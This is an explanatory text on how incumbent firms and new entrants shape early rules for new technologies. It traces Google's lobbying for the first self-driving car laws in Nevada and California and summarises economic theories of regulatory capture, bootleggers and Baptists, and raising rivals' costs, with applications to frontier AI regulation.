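# How Incumbents and Entrants Shape Early Rules for Transformative AI

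## What are early rules, and who has the power to write them?

Early rules are the first statutes, regulations and official definitions that apply specifically to a new technology. The first rules for self-driving cars in the United States came in June 2011, when Nevada passed a bill that Google had lobbied for. Rules for the most capable AI systems are very recent, and companies, states and Congress are still fighting over them. Lawmakers usually write early rules before anybody knows how people will use the technology or how much harm it can do. Many of the people who understand the technology best work for companies that hope to sell it, so those companies help write the rules. Companies that stand to lose customers to the technology also take part.

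An incumbent is a firm already established in a market when lawmakers write a rule, with assets and political ties to protect. An entrant is a firm entering or trying to enter a market that others already hold, or opening a new one. Both words describe a firm's position in one market at one time, and have little to do with its size. Stanford CIS's *Google Lobbies Nevada To Allow Driverless Cars* excerpts a *New York Times* report that calls Google a "giant search engine company", but Google was then an entrant in the car business because it had no car factories or dealers. In AI, Google is an incumbent, with its own data centers and frontier models and a vast existing audience for those models.

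A company's position can also change within a market. Waymo, which grew out of Google's car project, now runs commercial robotaxis in several cities and is the incumbent there. Amazon's subsidiary Zoox is an entrant, despite Amazon's money. In July 2026 federal regulators cleared Zoox to put up to 2,500 unconventional vehicles into commercial service. The Eno Center for Transportation's *Autonomous Vehicles Regulatory Landscape Update* expects this to increase competition among robotaxis.

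Transformative AI is AI that would bring about a transition comparable to or larger than the agricultural or industrial revolution. The term comes from Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker since renamed Coefficient Giving, and Karnofsky (2016) defined it this way in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Because readers kept taking the term to mean something milder, Muehlhauser charted six measures of human well-being and empowerment across recorded history in *What Open Philanthropy Means by "Transformative AI"*. The change after the industrial revolution was far larger than any caused by the Black Death or the two world wars. Self-driving cars would have a far smaller effect. Lawmakers who worry about transformative AI need something more concrete to regulate, and an obvious target is the frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose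 AI models.

### Who regulates a car

American law splits the regulation of driving in two. The federal government regulates the vehicle under the National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act of 1966. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), an agency of the Department of Transportation, issues safety standards for parts such as brake hoses, mirrors, seat belts, airbags and steering columns. Manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet the standards, and NHTSA tests some of them afterwards. Unlike regulators of new drugs and airliners, it does not approve new models before they go on sale. It can also investigate defects and order a recall, even where no standard covers the fault.

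The states regulate the driver and most of what happens on the road. NHTSA's 2017 guidance, *Automated Driving Systems 2.0*, lists their responsibilities: licensing drivers, registering vehicles, making and enforcing traffic law, inspecting cars if they choose, and regulating insurance and liability.

An automated driving system is hardware and software that performs the whole driving task without a human, at least under set conditions. It fits neither half of the scheme because the vehicle itself functions as the driver, as ACC Docket put it in an early survey of the field. If the software is bad at yielding to pedestrians, that could count as a vehicle defect, which is NHTSA's responsibility, or as poor driving, which is the state's. When Google began testing, neither government had a way to measure this kind of failure, because federal standards covered equipment and state driving tests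 examined people.

Federal rules were surprisingly permissive. NHTSA's *Federal Automated Vehicles Policy* (2016) acknowledged that a self-driving car of conventional design faced no specific federal legal barrier to sale, provided it met the existing standards. A company could keep the steering wheel and pedals, add sensors and a computer, and certify the car as usual. Removing the steering wheel was harder because many standards assume a driver with manual controls. A manufacturer that departs from those standards needs an exemption, which covers at most 2,500 vehicles a year. The Congressional Research Service's *Safety Considerations for Automated Passenger Vehicles* (2026) found that NHTSA had granted one such exemption by March 2026, to Nuro for a low-speed vehicle. NHTSA granted Zoox an exemption in July.

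Much of state law assumed a human driver. Some states required a driver to keep one hand on the wheel at all times. In 2016 NHTSA was willing to treat software as the "driver" for federal purposes and, according to Government Technology's *DOT Lays Out Role for States in Regulating Self Driving Cars*, asked the states to review their laws and do the same. Gaps remained in September 2025, when police in San Bruno, California, stopped an empty Waymo taxi after an illegal U-turn but could not write a ticket because, they said, their "citation books don't have a box for 'robot'" (Newsday, 2025). Rules that took effect on July 1, 2026 let California officers issue a "notice of AV noncompliance" and made the manufacturer responsible, according to *New Calif. Law Gives Police a Way to Cite Autonomous Vehicles*. A manufacturer that fails to report a notice to the state within the 72- or 24-hour deadline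 may lose its permit, under the California DMV's *Notice of Autonomous Vehicles Noncompliance* (2026).

NHTSA could have closed much of the gap itself by writing standards for automated driving, but it has moved slowly. In March 2026, the Congressional Research Service listed eleven regulatory actions on automated vehicles since 2018, only one of which had produced a final rule, on protecting occupants in a crash. In June, NHTSA also dropped the requirement that autonomous vehicles have foot-operated brakes. Meanwhile, 43 states had passed legislation on automated vehicles. The Department of Transportation had urged states in 2017 to leave the safety design and performance of these systems to it alone, but they did not have to follow that guidance, because overriding state law requires preemption.

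### Floors and ceilings

Preemption occurs when a higher level of government overrides state or local law. Federal preemption rests on the Constitution's Supremacy Clause, which makes federal law "the supreme Law of the Land". Congress can preempt expressly in a statute. Courts can also find that Congress did so implicitly, for instance where nobody could obey both laws at once, or where a state law obstructs what Congress set out to do.

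How much power a state loses to a federal rule depends on whether the rule is a floor or a ceiling. Suppose Congress requires every operator of driverless cars to report an injury crash within ten days, and one state wants the report within two. If the federal rule is a floor, the state can require two days, but no state can allow more than ten. If it is a ceiling, the two-day rule is void, and no state can require a report sooner than ten days. Congress could also set no deadline and forbid states to set their own, which would create a ceiling with no floor. A company that calls for "one national standard" might mean any of these.

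Real statutes set both floors and ceilings. ChangeLab Solutions, a public-health law group, gives the federal Clean Water Act as an example of a floor, since states may adopt stricter pollution limits and have done so. Federal car safety standards act as both a floor and a ceiling. The U.S. Code defines a motor vehicle safety standard as a "minimum standard", but under its preemption clause, once a federal standard is in effect, a state may regulate the same aspect of a vehicle's performance only with an identical standard. A state may still require more of vehicles it buys for its own use.

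That clause applies only where a federal standard exists. No federal standard yet governs how well software drives, which is the most important issue, so states have considerable room to regulate it. This is why states have acted while the federal government has not, and why companies that dislike state rules have had to ask Congress to change the law.

Lawsuits are a second opening, because a company can comply with every federal standard and still lose in court. The same statute provides that meeting a federal standard does not exempt a manufacturer from liability at common law, the judge-made law under which injured people sue. The Supreme Court has limited this protection. In *Geier v. American Honda* (2000), it blocked a suit over a missing airbag because regulators had wanted manufacturers to try a mix of restraints. In *Williamson v. Mazda* (2011), it allowed a suit over a rear seat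 that had only a lap belt, although federal rules permitted that belt. According to Duke University's *National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act* (2021), the cases differ in whether preserving the manufacturer's choice was a significant aim of the regulation.

The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Preemption* (2023) summarizes the usual arguments over whether federal law should broadly override state law. Supporters of broad preemption point to the benefits of uniform rules and the expertise of federal agencies. Opponents answer that states can experiment, that state governments are closer to voters, and that lawsuits compensate people for harms regulators failed to foresee. Either side can argue in good faith. A manufacturer that had to build fifty versions of one car would bear a real cost and pass some of it on to buyers. But a company that only wants weaker rules can also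 argue for uniformity, and the way to tell the difference is to look at what the proposed national rule would require.

### From sponsor to signature

Congress and the state legislatures make law in broadly the same way. A legislator, called the sponsor, introduces a bill. A committee holds hearings, amends the text and votes on whether to send it to the full chamber, and many bills die at this stage. If the full chamber passes the bill, the other chamber goes through similar steps (Nebraska has only one chamber), and the two must agree on a single text. The president or governor then signs or vetoes it. If the bill becomes law, an agency often has to write the detailed regulations.

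A company can supply a draft before the legislative process starts. Few legislators have staff who understand a new technology, so a bill's sponsor may welcome text from someone who does. Trade groups and companies sometimes prepare a model bill, a template statute that they offer to legislators in several states. A company that supplies a draft does not necessarily control the final text. The Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *How Google got states to legalize driverless cars* reports that Alex Padilla, the state senator who sponsored California's self-driving bill after meeting Google in January 2012, maintained that his office made the decisions.

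At the committee stage, companies testify and ask for changes that can reflect their business interests. In July 2026, the Washington, DC, council held a hearing on a bill to permit driverless commercial service. Uber and Lyft wanted the bill to state that autonomous vehicles could operate on their networks alongside human drivers. Waymo and Tesla saw no need for it, the Eno Center reports. These positions fit the companies' businesses. Uber and Lyft own networks and need access to other people's or companies' cars, while Waymo and Tesla build the driving systems and have their own apps.

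Rival interests fight over amendments, and industry does not always win. In 2012, the carmakers' trade association objected that Padilla's bill would leave its members liable if Google equipment failed on one of their cars. California's trial lawyers successfully lobbied to keep the carmakers liable. Committee votes can also be so close that a company may need to persuade only one member. In February 2026, a House panel advanced the SELF DRIVE Act, a bill for national self-driving rules, by 12 votes to 11, after one of the bill's two sponsors withdrew her support and voted no (Smart Cities Dive, 2026).

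Agency rulemaking gets less public attention than a vote in the legislature but can matter as much, because a statute may leave the hardest technical questions to the agency. It also favors organizations that have engineers. At a hearing of California's motor vehicle department in March 2014, two Google representatives sat with the department's staff at the head tables and urged the state not to regulate too strictly. Other groups can also take part in rulemaking, or go to court after it ends. In August 2026 the Teamsters union sued the same department over rules that open the state's roads to autonomous trucks.

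Campaign spending continues throughout this process. Federal law bars corporations from using their own funds to give to candidates for Congress, but California and many other states allow corporate gifts to state candidates. A corporation that is not a federal contractor may also give as much as it likes to a super PAC, a committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give to candidates. The effect of this spending is hard to trace in the text of any bill because it may come earlier, by influencing who gets elected.

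### Why the first rules matter

The first statute has to define what it covers, and the definition decides which companies have obligations. Most American rules on automated driving borrow a scale from SAE International, an engineering standards body, that runs from Level 0 (a human does everything) to Level 5 (the system can drive anywhere a human could). A person must still watch the road at Level 2, while the system takes over that task from Level 3 up. According to the law firm Sidley's *Members of Congress Propose a New Bill to Regulate Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), the draft SELF DRIVE Act would put Levels 3 to 5 into federal law for the first time and require makers of those systems to prepare a safety case, a structured argument that the system is safe. A company selling a Level 2 system would not have to prepare one, however much its customers trusted the car.

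Definitions can also determine who may compete. In 2017, NHTSA advised states not to limit the testing or deployment of automated vehicles to motor vehicle manufacturers, noting that no data linked experience in building cars to the ability to do either safely. A state that ignored this advice would have excluded software companies, even if it had no rules about software.

A first law usually also names the agency responsible. *Self-driving cars get the go-ahead in Nevada* (Physics Today, 2011) reports that Nevada's 2011 act defined an autonomous vehicle and required the Department of Motor Vehicles to write the regulations. A motor vehicle department has experience with licenses and registrations. A consumer-protection or transit agency would have had different staff and habits, and would probably have attracted different lobbyists.

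Later bargaining starts from the rules already in force. Padilla said that Nevada's law helped him convince colleagues in California not to spend five years studying the matter first. Once a rule exists, anyone who wants to change it must get a new bill past every committee and vote, while supporters of the existing rule need to block that bill only once. This makes first rules hard to change, but not permanent. California revised its self-driving regulations as recently as April 2026, adding requirements on data reporting and emergency response.

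For both cars and AI, how strict a safety rule is and whether it favors particular firms have to be judged separately. A strict rule may protect the public and also shut out a competitor, while a permissive one may endanger the public and still favor the firm that helped draft it. Which features of an industry make its first safety rules strong or weak, and which make them favor particular firms?

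## Why would a company ask to be regulated?

Companies often fight rules that cost them money, but they also draft bills, pay lobbyists to promote them and sometimes defend costly rules against repeal. Economists and legal scholars have offered several explanations since the 1960s. Most of these explanations assume that a company wants profit, but they differ on how a rule could increase it and what could prevent that.

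### Who organizes, and for what

Contrary to what many social scientists had assumed, Olson (1965) argued in *The Logic of Collective Action* that members of a large group usually will not act together to further a common interest, even if they are rational and all agree on the goal. Each member enjoys the benefit whether or not they helped to win it. Imagine a tariff that costs 100 million households $10 a year each and earns ten manufacturers $50 million each. Together the households lose twice as much as the manufacturers gain, but no household would hire a lobbyist to save $10, while any manufacturer would hire one to keep $50 million.

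Large groups organize when somebody can compel people to join or offer them a separate benefit for joining. The American Medical Association attracted doctors with medical journals and help against malpractice suits, and its political power was a by-product. Most industries can organize without such inducements because they contain few firms. Olson cites a count of 421 trade associations in metal products, of which 153 had fewer than 20 members. Business as a whole is much harder to organize. About 5 percent of the members of the National Association of Manufacturers contributed about half of its money, and it often failed to stop laws it opposed. Companies should therefore have the most influence on narrow questions that concern one industry, such as the legal definition of a self-driving car. Companies that don't exist yet have no lobbyists, and neither do people whom the technology has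 yet to injure.

Olson explained which groups organize, and George Stigler, an economist at the University of Chicago, asked what an organized industry would want from government. In *The theory of economic regulation*, Stigler (1971) argued that regulation is, as a rule, "acquired by the industry and is designed and operated primarily for its benefit". He expected any industry with enough political power to seek control over entry rather than a cash subsidy, because a subsidy attracts new firms that claim a share. He estimated that quotas on imported oil cost Americans at least $5 billion a year. A cash subsidy of half that amount would have been worth as much to the refiners if they had not had to share it with new firms.

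Stigler's most detailed case, like that of self-driving cars, sets an incumbent against an entrant in transport. By 1930 trucks were taking freight from the railroads, mainly on short hauls, and every state soon limited how much a truck could weigh. Stigler reasoned that if the railroads had influenced those limits, the limits would be lowest where rail hauls were short and trucks competed hardest. He found that they were. States with many farm trucks or good roads tended to allow heavier trucks. Haul length, farm trucks and road quality together accounted for about half of the variation in limits for four-wheel trucks and a quarter for six-wheel trucks.

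Heavy trucks damage roads, so the weight limits weren't only a favor to the railroads. But Texas and Louisiana limited trucks to 14,000 pounds if they served one railroad station and 7,000 if they served two or more and so competed with the trains. The number of stations doesn't affect how much a truck damages the road.

Stigler's general claim goes well beyond this evidence. He also studied when states began to license occupations such as barbers and dentists, and admitted that those results were "not robust". An essay in ProMarket, a publication of the University of Chicago's Stigler Center, lists overclaiming first among the article's weaknesses. Readers now associate the article with regulatory capture, in which regulation comes to favor the regulated industry's interests over the public's. Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”* that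 Stigler never used the phrase in the article.

Peltzman (1976), in *Toward a More General Theory of Regulation*, amended the theory by considering what the politician wants. Suppose an official sets the price of a product to maximize political support. A higher price gains support from producers but loses support from consumers. If support is M(p, π), where p is the price and π is the industry's profit, the official raises the price until −∂M/∂p = (∂M/∂π) × (dπ/dp). At that point, the support lost through a slightly higher price equals the support gained through the extra profit.

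A small price cut hardly reduces profit when the price is near the one a monopolist would choose, so the official can lower the price a little to please consumers while barely hurting producers. Even an industry with friends in government will therefore get less than it wants. The official can also favor some firms over others, so particular firms may lose even when the industry as a whole gains.

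Peltzman's model also implies that regulating a new technology brings officials a larger political reward as demand grows or costs fall, because they have more wealth to hand out. New regulation has often come to fast-growing industries, such as electricity and telephones early in the twentieth century, trucking and airlines in the 1930s and 1940s, and cars and drugs in the 1960s. Peltzman found this pattern suggestive but wanted a systematic test. A more innocent explanation is that fast-growing industries create new hazards.

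### Bootleggers and Baptists

If officials have to please voters, a company that wants a favor from them benefits from finding a popular cause. Bruce Yandle noticed this after 1976, while reviewing proposed federal regulations as a government economist. He expected industry to welcome his objections to costly rules, but some industry representatives feared he would get the rules dropped.

*Bootleggers and Baptists* (Yandle, 1983) explains why companies ask to be regulated by comparing them with supporters of Sunday closing laws, which shut bars and liquor stores for the day. Baptists supported these laws on moral grounds, while bootleggers supported them because they shut down the legal competition. The Baptists made the laws respectable, and the bootleggers had money that politicians needed. The two groups could support the same law without liking each other or even meeting.

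Yandle has since applied the idea to AI in Reason magazine. People who fear a catastrophe would be the Baptists, and a frontier developer that expects a rule to hurt its competitors would be a bootlegger. The Baptists may still be right about the danger. One company can also be both, if its founders fear the technology and expect to profit from the rule, and an outsider will find it very hard to tell which motive came first.

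### How a rule can hurt rivals more

Bootleggers profit when the law closes their competitors, but a company can also profit from a rule that leaves its competitors open and burdens them more than it burdens the company. Economists call this strategy raising rivals' costs. *Raising Rivals' Costs* (Salop and Scheffman, 1983) compares it with predatory pricing, in which a large firm sells at a loss to drive out smaller ones. Raising rivals' costs doesn't require the firm to take such losses. For instance, a mandatory product standard may exclude rivals while costing a dominant firm almost nothing.

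Their model contains one dominant firm, which sets the price, and many small firms that follow it. If a rule raises the small firms' marginal cost (the cost of making one more unit), they produce less and the price can rise. The dominant firm gains if, at its original output, it can raise its price by more than its own average cost has risen. The possible price rise is:

ΔMC ÷ [1 + ε ÷ ((1 − σ) × εₛ)]

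Here ΔMC is the increase in the small firms' marginal cost, and σ is the dominant firm's market share. ε and εₛ are the elasticities of buyers' demand and the small firms' supply, which measure how strongly each quantity responds to price. Suppose the dominant firm has half the market, ε is 1 and εₛ is 2. The price can then rise by half of the small firms' extra cost, so if a rule adds $2 a unit to their costs, the dominant firm can charge $1 more. It gains as long as its own cost per unit rises by less than $1.

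Many compliance costs are fixed, meaning a company pays the same amount however much it sells. *Raising rivals fixed costs* notes that Salop and Scheffman modeled variable costs instead. A fixed cost gives a rival that stays in the market no reason to produce less, so a larger firm gains only if the cost makes some rival leave or keeps one from entering or expanding.

Suppose a safety rule costs every firm $5 million a year. That is 0.05 percent of revenue for a $10 billion firm and 0.01 percent for a $50 billion firm. The smaller firm's burden is five times as large relative to its revenue, but still too small to drive it out of the market. If these are the only two firms, each simply loses $5 million.

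Suppose the market also includes ten startups with revenue of $50 million each. Complying with the rule costs each startup $5 million, or 10 percent of its revenue, and all ten close. Their customers had been spending $500 million a year. If $50 million of that goes to the $50 billion firm and $10 million to the $10 billion firm, in proportion to their size, and each keeps 20 cents of every extra dollar as profit, the larger firm earns an extra $10 million. After paying $5 million to comply, it gains $5 million overall. The smaller firm earns only $2 million more, so it loses $3 million. A firm gains from this rule only if it picks up more than $25 million in sales.

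If lawmakers exempt firms with revenue under $500 million, the startups stay open and keep their customers. Both large firms then lose $5 million.

| Annual revenue | Compliance cost as a share of revenue | Yearly effect with no exemption | Yearly effect with firms under $500 million exempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| $50 million (each of ten firms) | 10% | Firm closes | None |
| $10 billion | 0.05% | $3 million loss | $5 million loss |
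| $50 billion | 0.01% | $5 million gain | $5 million loss |

The exemption creates a new problem for firms near the threshold. A firm that grows from $499 million to $500 million has to pay 1 percent of its revenue, a hundred times the share that the $50 billion firm pays. It might choose to stay small or sell itself to a larger company.

California's frontier AI law contains a revenue threshold. Lawmakers can also use a compute threshold, which applies a law only to AI models trained with more than a set amount of computation. In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Ball (2025) warns that a threshold based on a model's characteristics will cover more models as the technology advances, eventually including those of smaller firms that may be unable to comply. A rule that spares startups when it passes may therefore burden them a few years later.

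### Companies that need the law to change

Entrants often have a different problem from incumbents, because legislators wrote the existing rules with other businesses in mind. Biber, Light and colleagues describe how a new business model can fit poorly with a regulatory system built around incumbent firms. Some entrants plan for this mismatch from the start. In *Regulatory Entrepreneurship*, Barry and Pollman (2016) define the title term as going into a business whose success depends largely on getting the law changed.

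Google's self-driving cars are one example. Google already had a profitable and clearly legal search engine, but it entered the car business intending to persuade states to allow self-driving cars on their roads. Tesla planned from the start to sell cars directly to customers, which many states prohibited to protect dealers. It made more progress against those laws than much larger carmakers had.

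Besides conventional lobbying, such companies may start operating in a legal gray area, try to become "too big to ban" before regulators respond, and ask their customers to protest, as Uber did. They do not always need a new statute; sometimes a regulator's credible promise not to enforce the old one is enough. A company that wins in one state can also run the same campaign in the next, whereas a governor's political support usually doesn't extend beyond the state.

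Entrants can help the public by attacking rules that protect incumbents at consumers' expense, because they have the money and motive that individual consumers lack. But Barry and Pollman expect entrants to pursue the rules that suit them best, whether or not those rules suit anyone else. Entrants' preferences may also change as they succeed. Waymo is now an incumbent in several cities and has something to lose if the next entrant can easily get permission.

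### A race between learning and lobbying

Even a well-meaning government does not know which rules a new technology needs. Callander (2025), in *Regulating AI*, a short chapter from a National Bureau of Economic Research conference, describes the result as a race. Policymakers cannot learn how much harm a technology does until people use it, so they have to let the industry grow. As it grows, the industry gains money, more employees and customers who vote, a presence in more electoral districts, and perhaps a more sympathetic public image. Politicians who want to be reelected become less willing to oppose it. By the time policymakers know which rule they want, the industry may be able to block it.

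Policymakers have time to act if a harm becomes visible when a product has 10 million users and its makers can't block a bill until they have 50 million, but not if those numbers are reversed. This makes slow harms, such as a gradual loss of jobs, harder to regulate than harms that appear early, such as car crashes.

Growth also affects which technology an industry adopts. The first firms are usually the first to acquire political influence. If a later firm threatens to overtake them with a different approach, the first firms can lobby for a standard that favors their own. Later firms may foresee this and copy the established approach to avoid a political fight. The industry then settles on whatever technology its first firms happened to try. Callander regards this kind of lock-in as pure waste, whereas lock-in from practical experience at least makes firms better at what they do.

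Other economists have asked whether governments should delay a technology while they study it. In Callander's summary, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) support waiting if researchers can learn about the harms in a laboratory, without the industry growing. Gans (2024) considers harms that appear only in use, and finds that governments should sometimes let the industry grow despite the risk, or even speed it up to learn sooner. For example, researchers can test a self-driving car's brakes on a closed track, but they need real traffic to learn whether thousands of these cars worsen congestion. Learning through use is much safer if a government can later reverse course. Callander adds that reversing course becomes harder as the industry gains power.

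Companies may know about a danger before the government does. Callander and Li (2024) found that policymakers struggle to get this information from firms that hope to profit from the technology, and that more competition makes the problem worse. One possible reason is that a monopolist that admits to a danger may lose some sales, while one of five competitors that does so may lose its customers to the four that kept quiet.

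Callander suggests giving authority over AI to an independent agency, ideally a new one, before the industry becomes too strong. Hostile legislators would then need a supermajority in the Senate to weaken it. But the same requirement would protect an agency that the industry had captured. Stigler gives the example of the Civil Aeronautics Board, which regulated a single industry and did not allow one new major airline between its creation in 1938 and his article in 1971. An agency with a broader remit may instead do too little, as NHTSA's slow progress on automated driving suggests.

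Ball rejects a central regulator and proposes that the government authorize competing private bodies to certify developers that opt in. Competition could help if one body became too slow or too friendly with the industry, but it would also give developers a reason to choose the most lenient body. Ball's proposed safeguards would have to prevent that.

Callander also suggests keeping the sources of political power in separate companies, perhaps by separating the businesses with the most money from those with many employees and a popular product. These companies might then lobby against each other and reveal useful information as they do. Olson's evidence that business as a whole organizes badly gives this idea some support. But some of the richest companies in the world already combine data centers, AI models and popular products, and a government strong enough to divide them would have less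 need to do so. Separate companies could also fund the same trade association or super PAC. Callander and Li's finding also gives reason to doubt that more competition would make companies more forthcoming.

Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, also fears that companies will shape the rules but draws nearly the opposite conclusion. Dickinson argues that early laws for specific technologies entrench incumbents and lock in designs, and that courts can usually rely on the general law of fraud, contract and injury. Relying on general law works best for harms that a court can measure and a company can afford to pay for, and offers much less protection against a catastrophe.

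Callander's chapter presents an argument but no statistical test. Its clearest example of an industry with this kind of power is cryptocurrency, which became the largest political contributor in the 2024 US elections. Self-driving cars are at least one counterexample, since California added requirements in April 2026 even though robotaxis were already in commercial service.

### Can a rule help a company and the public?

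A rule that a company likes can still be a good one. ProMarket's *George Stigler 50 Years Later* (2022) acknowledges overwhelming evidence that private interests distort regulation, but denies that regulation is always worse than the problem it addresses. Peltzman's later work also allows that rules favoring large firms can be useful, according to Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022). Large drug companies can more easily afford to prove that a medicine is safe and effective, and many small banks closed under the rules that followed the financial crisis. Patients may still be better off with tested medicines, and depositors with safer banks.

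A company may even have a good reason to want its rivals to pay more. Suppose it already spends $5 million a year on safety tests and a competitor spends nothing. A law that requires the tests costs the first company nothing extra and the competitor $5 million a year. This is a textbook case of raising a rival's costs, but it also removes the competitor's reward for skipping the tests. Salop and Scheffman's measure of welfare would leave out part of the benefit because it covers only consumers and firms, and not, for example, a pedestrian whom a safer car avoids hitting.

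Private gain is still a reason for suspicion. A company that would profit from a rule may exaggerate the danger, or prefer an expensive safeguard to a cheap one that works equally well. Lawmakers can ask whether a version easier on small firms would protect people just as well, and whether the company would still support the rule if it had to bear the same burden as its rivals. Companies that oppose a rule deserve the same scrutiny, since they may profit from its absence.

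### Five predictions

These theories suggest five predictions about early rules for self-driving cars and AI, although some of the theories also give reasons to expect exceptions.

1. Incumbents seek definitions that fit what they own. Yandle mentions London weavers who secured a clause in Magna Carta requiring all cloth in the realm to match London's dimensions. Carmakers own factories, so they should favor laws that reserve self-driving cars for vehicle manufacturers; GM's model bill is a good test. Frontier developers should favor rules that resemble the safety procedures they already use.

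2. Entrants seek legal permission. A company may begin in a gray area, but investors, insurers and customers eventually want certainty. Entrants should therefore ask for statutes that expressly allow their business, even where no law clearly forbids it. If they consistently prefer silence, the prediction is wrong.

3. Many differing state laws unite rivals behind preemption. Competitors may disagree about what a rule should require, but they all have to pay lawyers and engineers to comply with fifty versions of it. The compliance example suggests an exception: the largest firms might tolerate a patchwork that their smaller rivals cannot afford.

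4. First rules persist. Yandle expected the winners of a costly political fight to defend what they had won, so that major reform would be rare unless something such as technology or production costs changed. AI is changing quickly, which may make its first rules less durable than those for cars.

5. Governments loosen rules to attract firms. Stigler thought it impossible to regulate only one part of an integrated market, because business would move elsewhere. States that want jobs and investment should therefore enter a regulatory race, a competition between governments that loosens or tightens their rules. In this case it should loosen them, except perhaps in a state such as California, whose customers and engineers companies would find hard to give up.

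## Why did an entrant write the first self-driving car laws?

Google was the first company to get an American state to pass a self-driving car law, and its early campaign fits the prediction that entrants want explicit permission. By January 2011, its test cars had driven more than 100,000 miles in California with a human "safety driver" behind the wheel. According to a 2014 Associated Press story, the company assumed that driverless cars were almost certainly illegal. It also feared that lawmakers reacting to a bad accident could set the technology back by years, so it decided to ask for rules first.

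That month, at the Consumer Electronics Show in Las Vegas, a lobbyist and former Nevada legislator named David Goldwater talked with Anthony Levandowski, one of the project's leaders. Google hired Goldwater after he suggested starting in Nevada, which tends to regulate lightly, before trying California, where the politics were harder.

### Two bills in Nevada

Nevada's Senate Bill 140 would ban texting and handheld phone use at the wheel, removing one of the attractions of a self-driving car. In February 2011, Goldwater told the state's Senate transportation committee that Google supported the ban but wanted an exemption for robotic cars. He said that seven test cars had driven more than 140,000 miles with only occasional human control, and that the governor's office and the director of the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) already supported allowing the technology (Nevada Legislature, 2011).

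Google got its exemption. Under the Nevada Legislature's *2015 Nevada Revised Statutes* (2015), a person is not "operating" a vehicle for the purposes of the ban if artificial-intelligence software is driving it and the law authorizes its autonomous operation. The exemption therefore depended on a second bill, AB 511, to authorize autonomous operation.

AB 511 combined Google's proposal with an unrelated one on parking for electric cars. At the hearing in April, General Motors' lobbyist presented the parking proposal and Goldwater presented Google's. Goldwater asked for no money or tax breaks and promised economic development, but when a member asked whether Google would commit to developing the technology in Nevada, he replied that it was "hard to commit to be somewhere". Nobody spoke against the bill, according to the Nevada Legislature's *Minutes of the Meeting of the Assembly Committee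 on Transportation* (2011). At least one carmaker, GM, had a lobbyist at the hearing, although the Associated Press reported that the bill passed too quickly for carmakers to influence it.

On the same afternoon that he asked the committee to welcome self-driving cars, Goldwater also helped incumbents there keep out another new kind of transport. He represented two taxi companies and supported a third company's objections to a bill that would have exempted a nonprofit ride service for older people from a licensing requirement.

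Both bills became law in June. The cars would become legal to drive on the street through the DMV's regulations, not through AB 511 itself, as Physics Today noted. According to the Nevada Legislature's *2013 Nevada Revised Statutes* (2013), the regulations had to cover requirements for the vehicles, insurance, minimum safety standards, testing, and the areas where companies could test.

### Who wrote Nevada's regulations?

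The original bill gave this work to Nevada's Department of Transportation. Calo (2011), in *Nevada Bill Would Pave The Road To Autonomous Cars*, welcomed the bill but found its definition of an autonomous vehicle unclear and even circular. The definition covered cars that used "artificial intelligence, sensors, and [GPS] coordinates" to drive themselves. This described Google's prototypes well but might also have included a Lexus that could park itself.

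Bruce Breslow, who led the DMV, had been fascinated by driverless cars since he saw an exhibit at the 1964 World's Fair. He shelved other projects and found the $200,000 needed to write the rules. His staff had only months to regulate a technology they did not know. Google sent David Estrada, a lawyer from its research division, to help, and Breslow credited him with making the regulations much shorter and less burdensome. At one drafting session, carmakers made suggestions and Google, rather than the DMV, answered them.

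In its *Adopted Regulation of the Department of Motor Vehicles* (2012), the Nevada DMV admitted that it lacked the expertise to set technical safety tests, so it asked for proof of experience instead. An applicant for a testing license had to have driven at least 10,000 miles in autonomous mode, post a bond of $1 million to $3 million depending on fleet size, and normally keep two people in each test car. The mileage rule was a sensible precaution, but it burdened later entrants more than Google, which had already driven far more than 10,000 miles. A startup would have to cover that distance in another state or at a test facility. The record does not show who proposed the rule. Google received the nation's first license to test self-driving cars on public streets, according to Scientific American's *Google Is My Pilot*.

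Police and insurers also influenced the regulations. They asked for a device that would store at least 30 seconds of sensor data from before a crash, and the department required one despite some carmakers' objections.

The regulation also defined the "operator" as the person who engages the vehicle's autonomous mode, even if that person is not in the car. This made it legally possible for a car to drive empty while a human remained responsible for its traffic violations.

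Florida legislators introduced similar bills in January 2012 to define the technology and authorize testing, and the state had enacted a law by that summer. Nevada's DMV expected other states to use its rules as a template.

### California's SB 1298

California State Senator Alex Padilla introduced *SB 1298* in February 2012. The final text (California Legislature, 2012) repeats Nevada's 30-second recorder requirement almost word for word and, like Nevada's rules, excludes driver-assistance features such as adaptive cruise control.

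Two of its definitions mattered especially to Google. The "operator" is the person in the driver's seat or, if nobody is sitting there, the person who "causes the autonomous technology to engage". The "manufacturer" is the company that builds a vehicle with the technology built in or the one that later "modifies the vehicle by installing autonomous technology". Sergey Brin, Google's co-founder, said at the time that the company had no plans to make its own cars. It didn't need to, because fitting sensors and a computer to a Toyota Prius made Google a manufacturer under this definition, able to test the car and apply to put it into public use. If the definition had covered only carmakers, Google would have had to find a partner first.

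The California Assembly Committee on Appropriations' *Bill Analysis* (2012) lists Google and the Motor and Equipment Manufacturers Association among the bill's supporters. The opponents were two carmakers' associations, the Alliance of Automobile Manufacturers and Global Automakers, and a group called Consumer Alert. They raised concerns about liability and the collection of consumers' data.

Google's hardest argument was over cars with nobody inside. Howard Posner, who analyzed the bill for the Assembly's transportation committee, thought lawmakers should not authorize them until the technology was ready. The committee proposed removing that part of the bill and inviting companies to return with better test data. Jon Ross, representing Google, warned that this would tell the industry "not here — we want you to do this somewhere else", according to Consumer Watchdog's *Google Says California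 Legislators Could Drive Away Robotic Cars*. Ross could point to Nevada and Florida, which had left open a path to driverless cars. Google could easily have moved some test cars to Nevada, but moving its engineers would have been much harder. Legislators had little way of knowing how much Google would move.

The final bill still allowed autonomous cars but gave the DMV control over their approval. Companies could test only with a driver in the seat, ready to take over, and with $5 million of insurance, a bond or proof that they could insure themselves. Nobody could use an autonomous car outside testing until the DMV approved the manufacturer's application. The department had to approve a car it found safe, but if the car could drive with nobody inside, the department could add requirements or insist on a driver. The legislature gave the DMV until January 1, 2015, to adopt the regulations.

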